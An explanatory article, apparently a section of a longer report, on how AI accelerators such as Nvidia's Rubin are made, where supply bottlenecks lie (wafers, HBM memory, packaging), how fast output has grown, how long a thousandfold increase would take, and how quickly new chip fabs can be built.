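# Could AI chip output grow thousands of times, and what would factory limits and conflict between states do to it?

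## How is an AI chip made, and who makes the parts?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the huge amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, sells the best-known ones, and Google and Amazon design their own. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the research institute Epoch AI. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), made nearly all the leading-edge ones.

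Some forecasts of fast AI progress, and some industrial plans, assume that the world can multiply AI chip output by tens or even thousands. Whether it can depends a lot on how companies make the chips, so it helps to follow one current product, Nvidia's Rubin accelerator, from start to finish. Rubin is the successor to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

The product sold as an AI chip is a package of many pieces of silicon, called dies. Each Nvidia Rubin package holds two large logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of memory that feed them data. Each logic die measures around 800 mm², which HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* describes as the limit of what can be manufactured. This limit exists because the machines that print the circuits can expose only a certain area in one shot. To fit more silicon than that in one accelerator, Nvidia has to join dies together.

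### Design and masks

Design comes first and takes the longest. In *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Grunewald and Phenicie estimate that designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or more. Engineers specify what the chip should do, turn that into an abstract model of the circuit, and use specialised software to convert the model into a physical layout. They simulate the layout repeatedly because mistakes get expensive later. Google deployed its second AI chip 27 months after its first, and the next generations at 15-month intervals.

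From the start, the designers work to one process node, which is a generation of manufacturing technology with its own rules for how circuits can be laid out. Node names such as 3 nm and 2 nm once referred to the size of a feature on the chip, but are now closer to model numbers. Rubin belongs to TSMC's 3 nm family. If TSMC runs short of capacity, Nvidia can't have Samsung make the chip from the same files, because switching to another company's process means redoing much of the physical design.

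When the layout is final, the designer sends it to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The foundry uses the file to make photomasks, the stencils for printing each layer of the circuit. A set often costs tens of millions of dollars at advanced nodes, and an error found after this point adds months and requires a second set, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* reported that Rubin's first samples were back in Nvidia's labs by October 2025. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) reported that the chip was moving into mass production by April 2026. Rubin therefore took about half a year to go from a working sample to volume manufacturing, on a process that TSMC already knew well.

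### Hundreds of steps on a wafer

A chip factory, or fab, works on wafers, which are polished discs of very pure silicon 300 mm across. Every die on a wafer goes through the process together. Machines lay down a thin film and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects the mask's pattern onto the coating. Developing removes part of the coating, and another machine etches away the film that is no longer covered. The fab strips off the remaining coating, cleans the wafer and repeats these steps for the next layer, building first the transistors and then the layers of metal wiring that connect them. Between these steps, other tools implant atoms that change the silicon's electrical behaviour, or grind the surface flat. Grunewald and Phenicie describe the process as almost fully automated, with hundreds of steps.

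Making chips takes expertise as well as the right machines. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described process development in an interview as a search over a very large number of variables. Engineers adjust pressures, temperatures and chemical mixtures on every tool in the sequence to improve yield, speed and power use at the same time. Patel thinks a lot of this work depends on the intuition of people who have spent their careers on a single step.

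There are few public figures for how long a wafer spends in the fab. A common rule of thumb for leading-edge chips is about three months, but this estimate is less certain than the other durations given here.

Lithography uses two kinds of machine. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines shine light with a wavelength of 193 or 248 nm through the mask and a set of lenses. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, which can print much finer lines. Glass absorbs this light, so EUV machines steer it with mirrors, and the mask is itself a mirror. According to an engineer at the design-software company Synopsys, quoted in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, a scanner has six mirrors and each absorbs roughly 40% of the light, which would leave under 5% at the wafer. The light comes from a plasma made by hitting tin droplets with a laser, a process with an efficiency of only a low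 single-digit percentage. DUV machines can still produce quite fine patterns if the fab splits one layer into two or four exposures, but this method, called multi-patterning, takes longer and adds chances for error. Even leading-edge fabs use both kinds of machine, with EUV for the most demanding layers and DUV for the others.

Chipmakers state a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of blank wafers that enter the line each month. TSMC has raised its target for 3 nm to 165,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng (2026) of the market research firm IDC. That target includes wafers for all products, including phone processors.

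### Memory, packaging and racks

Manufacturers test the finished wafer and then saw it into dies. Yield is the share of dies that work, and it is lower for large dies because a speck of dust ruins one die whatever its size. The same number of specks therefore ruins a much larger share of the dies on a wafer with sixty than on one with six hundred. Epoch AI gives 50–85% as the typical yield for advanced nodes.

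Meanwhile, memory companies make the package's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in their own fabs. HBM is a stack of DRAM dies with vertical wires running through the silicon. Putting it beside the processor lets data move much faster than it could from memory elsewhere on the board. According to Nvidia, Rubin carries up to 288 GB of the newest generation, HBM4, in stacks of twelve dies. Its eight stacks contain 96 memory dies, compared with two logic dies in the processor. Each stack also has its own logic die. HBM is the most expensive part of the package, and Epoch AI estimates that it made up 60% of the main designers' chip component costs in 2025.

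Packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places them on a shared base that carries the dense wiring between them. Packaging has to succeed nearly every time, because a failure can ruin two good logic dies and eight good memory stacks. Epoch AI puts the yield at 95–99% for the mature form of CoWoS and assumes a somewhat lower yield for CoWoS-L, the newer form that Blackwell and Rubin use.

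Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for testing and cutting the wafer, then about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and testing. Elsewhere, Epoch AI places logic fabrication about 16 weeks before shipment, so these figures are approximate. Adding the rule of thumb for time in the fab gives roughly half a year from blank wafer to finished accelerator on sale. Even a foundry with idle machines that starts more wafers today would therefore need about that long to deliver more accelerators.

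The packages then go into servers. Two Rubin packages and one ordinary processor form what Nvidia calls a superchip, and two superchips go into a tray. Nvidia sells 18 of these trays as a liquid-cooled rack of 72 accelerators, wired to work as one machine. Figures for how long rack assembly takes are hard to find. Once assembled, the rack needs a data centre with enough power and cooling to run it.

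### From one wafer to finished chips

How many Rubins come out of a wafer? Epoch AI's method ignores a 3 mm rim, which leaves a usable disc 294 mm across with an area of about 67,900 mm². Dividing by 800 mm² gives 85 dies. But rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle, and a standard correction removes the partial ones at the edge. With *d* for the diameter and *A* for the die area:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A) ≈ 85 − 23 = 62

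The rest is short:

- 62 dies × 60% yield ≈ 37 working dies
- 37 working dies ÷ 2 per package ≈ 18.5 packages
- 18.5 packages × 95% packaging yield ≈ 18 accelerators

The 60% yield is the least certain number. It is Epoch AI's central estimate for Blackwell's B200, whose dies are about the same size but come from an older TSMC process, and Rubin's yield could be quite different. Epoch AI's range for the B200 is 40% to 70%, which would give 12 to 21 accelerators per wafer. The 95% is also an assumption. Still, the calculation shows that a foundry can raise output substantially without new machines by improving a process's yield, up to the limit of 100%.

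A million Rubin GPUs, at 18 per wafer, would take about 56,000 wafers, or a third of TSMC's monthly production target for 3 nm. They would also need 8 million memory stacks containing 96 million DRAM dies.

### The firms and their countries

Few industries of this size rest on so few suppliers.

| Stage | Main firms | How concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (US); Huawei (China) | Nvidia had about half of units sold and over 66% of computing capacity by late 2025, on Epoch AI's count |
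| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), with optics from Zeiss (Germany) | ASML is the only maker of EUV machines |
| Other wafer tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | A few large firms, each strong in different steps |
| Logic wafers | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); Intel (US) | TSMC has roughly 90% of advanced capacity |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | These three make most of it |
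| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | TSMC controls essentially all CoWoS capacity |

TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. In the last quarter of 2025 it took 70.4% of foundry revenue, followed by Samsung with 7.1% and China's SMIC in third place, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). That market includes many older, simpler chips. IDC's broader definition also includes companies that manufacture their own non-memory chips, and Zeng expects TSMC's share under it to reach only 44% in 2026. For AI, the relevant figure is TSMC's share of advanced capacity, which analysts estimate at roughly 90%. Epoch AI uses a range of 85–95% for 5 nm and below.

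TSMC has some competition at the newest node. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first wasn't due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those products were a laptop processor and a phone processor, and making small dies early doesn't show that a company can make large AI dies by the million. A newcomer would also need EUV machines, which only five companies use in volume production, according to Semiconductor Engineering: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK hynix and Micron. A sixth, Japan's Rapidus, plans to start in 2027.

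Three companies supply the memory stacks, but a buyer can't switch between them at will, because a memory maker has to get its stacks approved for a particular accelerator before it can sell them, and that takes time. When TechInsights took apart a Blackwell accelerator for its *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), all eight memory stacks came from SK hynix, though one teardown is weak evidence of overall market shares.

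### The scarcest input sets the output

An accelerator with no memory is useless, and so is memory with no package to go in. For Rubin, then, monthly output is roughly the smallest of three numbers:

- logic wafers × 18
- HBM stacks ÷ 8
- the number of packages TSMC can assemble

The part in shortest supply limits how many AI chips can be made, so making more of the most plentiful part doesn't raise output. Doubling the supply of the scarcest part helps only until the next scarcest becomes the limit. Similarly, lithography machines limit wafer production earlier in the supply chain, and electricity limits how many finished racks can run at the end of it.

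The bottleneck in AI chip production has already moved more than once. Epoch AI estimates that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used 99% of CoWoS packaging capacity in early 2025. TSMC expanded quickly, and their share fell to around 84% by the end of the year, while their share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose to 97%. The quarterly figures rely on guesses about inventories, but the shift from packaging to memory is large enough that it's probably real.

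Logic looked like less of a constraint, since the four used only about a tenth of advanced wafers in 2025. Other customers used the rest, and Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four together. AI companies could therefore grow for a while by outbidding makers of phones and laptops, which is much faster than waiting for a new fab. This slack appears to be running out. By September 2026, TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) was attributing record foundry sales partly to continued supply constraints in the advanced processes that AI processors use.

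## How large is today's output, and what would thousands of times more mean?

Despite these shortages, the companies that design AI chips sell millions of them every quarter. Most don't disclose exact numbers, so the best public figures are estimates. Epoch AI has estimated quarterly sales for the five largest designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Adding up the four quarters from October 2024 to September 2025, in the January 2026 edition of the data, gives roughly:

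- 10 million chips
- 11.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power
- 6.8 gigawatts of chips, counting only the power that the chips themselves draw at full load

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit based on the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to H100e by dividing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. These speeds are theoretical, and actual performance can be quite different.

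The 6.8 GW figure covers only the chips. Servers, networking and cooling also use electricity, so Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to include them, which would bring the total to 17 GW.

Those figures cover one year's sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that the installed stock, meaning all chips sold so far, had passed 15 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that this stock tripled during 2025. Running every chip sold through 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW, around the peak demand of New York State. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gave a much lower figure of "over 10 gigawatts". The two figures are compatible if the lower one covers only the chips, since dividing 30 GW by 2.5 to get the chips' share gives 12 GW.

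Output has grown since then. At the latest growth rate, about 2.5 times a year, output in the twelve months to September 2026 would have been around 29 million H100e. This figure is an extrapolation, unlike the sales estimates above.

### How good are the estimates?

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, but doesn't consistently say how many chips of each type it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates those numbers by dividing the revenue among chip models, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and then dividing each portion by an estimated average price. The price is a weak point because the assumed range for the H100 in 2023 is $27,000 to $35,000, and the same revenue implies 30% more chips at the lowest price than at the highest.

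Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. That seems fairly good for a method that starts from revenue.

Output is harder to estimate for the other designers. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue and divides it by an estimated chip price, which is the cost of the parts plus Broadcom's margin. The Amazon estimates are based mainly on a company disclosure about one chip, Trainium2, and the Huawei estimates on outside analysts. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in its Amazon ones.

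In most of the 90% intervals, the top is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI's interval for Nvidia's B300 in the third quarter of 2025 is narrower, at 460,000 to 640,000 chips. The interval for Google's TPUv7, which had only just started shipping, is wider, at 24,000 to 78,000. The totals leave out smaller designers such as Cerebras and Groq, and they count chips at delivery, before they are installed in data centres. They also include chips that owners have since retired, though this matters little while the stock is growing so fast.

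### Growth since 2023

Computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, it doubles every nine months. In 2023 the rate was roughly 6 times a year, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

This finding, from October 2026, replaces an often quoted doubling time of seven months. Epoch AI got the older figure by fitting a single trend to sales from 2022 onwards, which gave growth of 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1). That trend mixes the surge of 2023 with the slower growth that followed, so the slower rate is the better one for projections from today.

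Growth may have slowed further within the period since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July 2026 fiscal quarter. 2023 also looks like the exception over a longer period, since Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

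### The multiple depends on the unit

"Ten times more AI chips" could mean ten times more packages, silicon, power or computing speed, and these have grown at very different rates. The table compares the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. The sums use Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips. Spending is in constant 2025 dollars and comes from Epoch AI's price-performance data.

| Unit | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Multiple |
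|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 2.25 million | 2.70 million | 1.2 |
| Spending on chips | $32 billion | $51 billion | 1.6 |
| Large logic dies, Nvidia only | 1.07 million | 1.92 million | 1.8 |
| Power of the chips alone | 1.06 GW | 2.12 GW | 2.0 |
| Computing power | 1.36 million H100e | 3.89 million H100e | 2.9 |

The number of chips is probably the least informative of these measures. It counts Google's small TPU v5e, worth about 0.2 H100e, the same as a B300, worth 2.5. It also misses growth in the amount of silicon. Nvidia sold slightly fewer packages in the later quarter than in the earlier one, but the foundry had to produce 1.8 times as many good dies for Nvidia because most of the later packages were Blackwells, which have two large dies where an H100 has one. Dies or wafers are the right unit for questions about factories, and wafer demand grows in proportion to the number of dies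 if their size and yield stay about the same.

For Google's TPUs, by contrast, almost all the growth in computing power came from better chips. In the third quarter of 2025 Google received about 780,000 TPUs, worth 0.8 million H100e. A year later Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000, worth 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The estimates come from different editions of the data, so the close match in unit numbers may be partly a coincidence, but the average chip clearly became much more powerful.

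The multiples are larger still for inference, which means running a trained model rather than training it. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that capacity for agentic inference, where a model works through long tasks using tools, had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit computing power. The inference measure takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed, which makes sense because a processor does no useful work while it waits for data.

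Measured performance can improve far more than chip specifications suggest. In SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX*, a test on one model, the B300 delivered 12 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. On specifications alone, Epoch AI puts the B300's advantage at about 2.3 times. SemiAnalysis ran the B300 with 4-bit numbers and the H100 with 8-bit numbers, so part of the gain comes from the number format. That part will be hard to repeat, because formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

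So a claim that AI capacity could grow a thousandfold is much weaker if it means inference capacity than if it means wafers. Inference capacity could grow partly through better memory, faster links and design changes, whereas making a thousand times as many wafers requires fabs to process a thousand times as much silicon.

### More chips or better chips?

AI 2027, a widely discussed scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, came with a forecast that separates these two sources of growth. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected chip efficiency to increase by a factor of 1.35 each year and chip volume by a factor of 1.65, for combined growth of about 2.2 times a year.

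Dean defines efficiency as computing speed per unit of silicon area. He projected that Nvidia's Rubin would be about 6 times as fast as the H100 but use 2.4 times as much silicon. Efficiency would therefore rise 2.5 times over three years, or about 1.35 times a year. Without adjusting for area, larger packages would look like better technology, even though each one takes a larger share of a wafer.

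In his model, volume depended mostly on packaging and high-bandwidth memory. He expected capacity for both to double each year, then reduced that by a factor of 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make. He thought wafers would not be the bottleneck before 2028 because AI chips used so little of the leading-edge supply. From then on, he expected wafer limits to slow volume growth to about 1.25 times a year.

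How has the forecast held up? It was a bit low on computing power:

| | Dean's forecast | From Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in 2024 | 5 million H100e | 5.3 million |
| Sold in 2025 | 11 million H100e | about 14 million |
| Installed at end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 21 million |
| Sold in 2026 | 25 million H100e | about 36 million if growth stayed at 2.5 times |

The 2024 sales figure is Dean's estimate of the recent past. The 2025 figures combine Epoch AI's 2024 total with its finding that 2.7 times as much computing power was added in 2025 as in 2024. The last row is the least certain, because Rubin's arrival could raise sales late in 2026 or mostly in 2027. The 2025 result was about 30% above the forecast, which is much more than rounding error but within the uncertainty of the sales estimates.

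The forecast was further off on electricity. Dean expected AI data centres to need 15 GW in 2025 and 29 GW in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold through 2025 would need 30 GW if they all ran at full load at once, which is twice Dean's number for that year.

For Nvidia, at least, the extra growth seems to have come from volume. The company's output of large dies grew 1.8 times in the year to the third quarter of 2025, a little faster than Dean's 1.65. A Blackwell B200 is worth about 2.5 H100e but has two dies, so each die is only about 1.26 times as fast as an H100's in 8-bit arithmetic. Growth of 1.35 times a year would have produced a larger improvement over the two years between those generations. Nvidia's average performance also rose without any technical advance, because the company stopped selling many H20s, a version of Hopper deliberately slowed for China.

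Efficiency also improves in jumps. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, but it barely moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips replaced older ones. A growth rate measured over a single year can therefore be too high or too low.

### How long a thousandfold increase would take

Terafab, the chip factory project of Elon Musk's companies, aims for roughly 50 times today's output. A chip production feedback loop, in which AI and robots build the factories that make more AI chips, would involve growth of 1,000 times or more. Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, have put the physical ceiling on Earth at about 100,000 times today's output.

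If output multiplies by *g* each year, then after *t* years it has multiplied by *g* to the power *t*. Setting that equal to the target multiple *M* and taking logarithms gives:

t = ln(M) / ln(g)

For a thousandfold increase at 2.5 times a year, this is 6.91 ÷ 0.92, or about 7.5 years. Other combinations are below.

| Growth per year | 50 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (computing power sold, since 2024) | 4.3 years | 7.5 years | 12.6 years |
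| 2.0 (chip power, year to Q3 2025) | 5.6 years | 10 years | 16.6 years |
| 1.65 (Dean's chip volume to 2027) | 7.8 years | 13.8 years | 23 years |
| 1.25 (Dean's chip volume after 2027) | 17.5 years | 31 years | 52 years |

These are extrapolations, not forecasts. They show what would happen if a growth rate continued, and give no reason to think that it will.

The growth rate matters much more than the starting point. Suppose the target is a fixed amount, such as a terawatt of chips a year, and current output is half the estimate. If output grows 2.5 times a year, reaching the target would take nine months longer than expected. A thousandfold increase takes almost two years longer at 2.5 times a year than at the old rate of 3.3, and a fall to 1.25 would add more than two decades.

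A thousandfold increase in computing power would require less than a thousandfold increase in silicon if chips also get faster. At Dean's two rates, the computing power sold each year would reach 1,000 times its starting level after about 8.6 years, when each unit of silicon would be 13 times as fast and the industry would be making 75 times as much of it. Making 1,000 times as much silicon would take nearly 14 years at the same rates, and annual sales of computing power would then be more than 60,000 times the starting level. People who disagree about whether "a thousand times more" is plausible may well be arguing about these two different targets, which differ by a factor of 60 in computing power.

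The AI chips sold in the year to September 2025 draw 6.8 GW of power. Selling a thousand times as many would add 6.8 terawatts of demand every year, or 17 terawatts with servers and cooling. But leading chips have been getting about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI. If that continued for 7.5 years, a thousandfold increase in computing power would need only about 80 times as much electricity. With servers and cooling, that would still add over a terawatt of demand each year.

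Chip volume may not be able to keep growing at its recent pace. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the AI buildout, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. AI companies can outbid other buyers for leading-edge wafers, but Epoch AI estimates that AI's share was already about 12% in 2025, so taking every wafer would allow only a roughly eightfold increase. If total capacity stood still and AI's use of wafers grew 1.65 times a year, AI companies would reach that limit in a little over four years. A thousandfold increase would require the world's leading-edge fabs to produce about 120 times as many wafers as they did in 2025, even if every wafer went to AI.

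## How fast can chip factories be added?

So far, AI companies have got most of their extra silicon by taking a larger share of existing wafer production. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper sceptical of fast AI progress, estimates that Nvidia's AI chips used very roughly 20,000 wafers a year in early 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers used about 12% of the supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers at 3 to 5 nm in 2025, or around 400,000 wafers. Because the 2023 figure is so rough and covers only Nvidia, the real increase may have been well under 20-fold, but AI's use of wafers clearly grew much faster than the industry's capacity to make them.

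Larger orders take longer to fill. According to the 2023 paper, anyone can rent an AI chip within minutes, but getting a quarter's worth of extra production requires serious negotiation with TSMC, and getting much more than that requires building fabs.

### Moving wafers from phones and PCs to AI

The roughly eightfold gain from taking every leading-edge wafer can happen only once, and it shrinks as AI's share of wafers rises. If AI's wafer use grew 1.8 times in 2026, as Nvidia's die output did in 2025, and total supply grew by a fifth, AI's share would now be 18%. Taking the remaining wafers would then multiply AI chip output by about 5.5.

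AI's 12% share of the wafer supply is uncertain because Epoch AI estimates that supply by dividing TSMC's revenue at each node by a likely price per wafer, then scaling up to include other foundries. If wafers cost 20% more than Epoch AI assumes, the supply was smaller and AI's share was about 14%.

In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel said that phone and PC makers have no more capacity to give up, and pointed out that Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK hynix. That is hard to reconcile with a share of 12% only a few months earlier.

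Epoch AI counts only accelerators, while TSMC reports a broader category, high-performance computing, which also includes ordinary processors and network chips. This category made up 57% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). A year later it was 68%, and phones were down to 21%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. If revenue is a fair guide to capacity, switching every phone wafer to high-performance computing would expand that category's capacity by less than a third.

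The rest would have to come from other chips in the same category, many of which AI data centres also need. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that AI agents were increasing demand for ordinary processors, and that TSMC was dividing its wafers among chip types to keep them in balance. A factor of two to four therefore seems more realistic than eight, though this is a guess.

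Reallocation also takes time because customers reserve capacity in advance. Patel says Google asked TSMC for more wafers late in 2025, after Nvidia had already committed, and was offered perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. He says he pieced this together from supply-chain data, so the details may be off. He also thinks TSMC prefers to give wafers to makers of ordinary processors because it expects that business to grow more slowly but more steadily.

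### What older fabs could add

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already use versions of the 5 nm process, and Epoch AI's supply figure includes it, so the 5 nm fabs aren't really a fallback. The spare capacity would have to come from 7 nm, which accounted for 11% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, argued for using 7 nm capacity. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a Blackwell B100 performs a little over 1,000 trillion. Some of that threefold gain came from better design, which a new 7 nm chip could copy. He guessed that TSMC has about as many 7 nm wafers as 3 nm ones and that each might provide half as much computing power. If so, all the world's 7 nm capacity would add about as much computing power as half the 3 nm capacity.

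Dylan Patel thought this was too generous. He said that Blackwell beats Hopper by around 20 times when serving large models quickly, a much bigger gap than the difference in their arithmetic speeds. But the two chips come from the same process family, so the comparison mostly shows how much design and networking matter, and designers could bring some of those gains to 7 nm. His better argument is that larger transistors leave room for less computing on each die, so a model has to run across more chips. Data moves at tens of terabytes per second within a chip, but only about one terabyte per second between chips in a rack and roughly a tenth of that between racks.

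Older fabs could therefore provide a useful one-off addition, probably well under 50%, but their chips would use more electricity for the same work. Patel accepts that companies might use them if computing power became valuable enough.

### Building a new fab

Any growth beyond this needs new fabs. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* measures the time from the start of construction to volume production. In 2026, SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, reported that Wei had said there were "No shortcuts" and had given a longer estimate, which includes the time to raise output afterwards.

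| Period | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start of construction to volume production, East Asia | 28–32 months | McKinsey |
| Start of construction to volume production, Europe | 40–50 months | McKinsey |
| Start of construction to volume production, some US fabs | over 50 months | McKinsey |
| Building a fab | 2–3 years | Wei |
| Ramping it up afterwards | 1–2 years | Wei |
| Developing a new process, building capacity and ramping up | 5–7 years | TSMC |

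Wei's two stages add up to three to five years, the same range the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for a fab. McKinsey's East Asian figure is probably shorter because a fab can begin volume production before it reaches full output. The five to seven years apply to a company introducing a new process, so they also apply to a newcomer with no process of its own.

A new chip factory needs land, permits, a large electricity connection and a lot of water. McKinsey lists permitting among the causes of delay in the United States.

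The core of a chip factory is the clean room, a hall where fans constantly push filtered air past the machines to keep dust off the wafers. The floor must be stable enough for machines that align patterns to within a few nanometres. Builders install systems around and beneath the hall to supply purified water, gases and chemicals. Newer processes also need more equipment for the same number of wafers, because they use more mask layers and every layer takes machine time. McKinsey counts about 40 mask layers for a 65 nm chip and up to 110 for a leading-edge one.

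Suppliers used to deliver chipmaking tools in three to six months, but delivery now reportedly takes up to eight, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. An EUV machine arrives in pieces on several aircraft, and Patel says that shipping, reassembling and testing it takes many months. TSMC's second Arizona fab gives a rough idea of how long it takes to install tools and start production. In October 2026 the building was complete and TSMC was moving tools in, with production due in the third quarter of 2027, according to the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026). That is 9 to 11 months, not counting the installation work done before then.

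To qualify a new factory, engineers run test wafers to show that each tool, and then the whole sequence, gives the right results. A wafer must pass through every step, so one missing type of tool can hold up the entire line.

A new fab's yield starts low because early wafers contain many defective dies. Engineers trace the defects, adjust the process and try again. If a wafer spends about three months in the fab, they see the full effect of a change to an early step only about three months later. They can measure wafers along the way and run many experiments in parallel, but they can complete only about four rounds in sequence each year. Extra money doesn't speed this up much, but experience does, so a second fab running a familiar process should ramp up faster than the first.

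A company can overlap a lot of the other work. It can order tools and train staff while the building goes up, and start installing tools in one part of the clean room while builders finish another. It can also build many fabs at once if there are enough workers and tools. But it can't install tools until there is a clean room for them, or start learning how to raise yield until the line is running.

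TSMC announced in October 2026 that it would add another 3 nm fab in Tainan, with production in the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, well below McKinsey's range, so TSMC had presumably done some of the preparation beforehand.

Location affects cost less than it affects time, at least after subsidies. McKinsey estimates that a standard fab for older logic chips costs about 10% more to build in the United States than in Taiwan, and up to 35% more to run. Building one in mainland China can cost up to 40% less than in Taiwan. Construction workers in the United States cost four or five times as much per hour as in Asia, but tools cost about the same everywhere. Wei said that TSMC's latest commitment in Arizona, an extra $100 billion, would probably build four or more fabs, including packaging plants, which suggests that a leading-edge fab costs roughly $25 billion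 or less on average.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that chip capacity can grow substantially in just under two years at normal cost, and that faster expansion gets steeply more expensive. In the model, the extra cost rises with the fourth power of the speed of expansion for computing equipment, compared with the square for ordinary capital, so doubling the speed multiplies the extra cost by 16 instead of 4. These numbers are assumptions, and two years looks optimistic given the construction times above, but a steeply rising cost fits a process in which some steps can't start until others finish.

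### What TSMC is building

TSMC spent about $41 billion on fabs and equipment in 2025. It budgeted $52–56 billion for 2026, then raised that to $60–64 billion in July. Between 70% and 80% of the budget is for advanced processes, and 10% to 20% is for packaging, testing, masks and some smaller items. In October TSMC left the budget unchanged and predicted that its sales would grow 44% in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so reaching even the bottom of the range would require over $19 billion in the last quarter, compared with less than $14 billion in the third.

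TSMC is building and equipping around 20 fabs at once, up from the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. In July, chief executive C.C. Wei said TSMC planned 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, and he listed three new 3 nm fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. TSMC is also converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm, which is faster than building new fabs but reduces the supply of 5 nm wafers. It expects 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, though from a small base.

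Even TSMC seems to have been surprised by demand. Cliff Hou, a senior operations executive at the company, said that by July its expected need for equipment had reached 1.9 times the original estimate. The 2026 budget rose only about 15% that month, so most of the extra tools are presumably for later years. On the July call, finance chief Wendell Huang said he foresaw no bottlenecks in the expansion plans because TSMC books tools well in advance. The longer delivery times suggest that other chipmakers may find bottlenecks harder to avoid.

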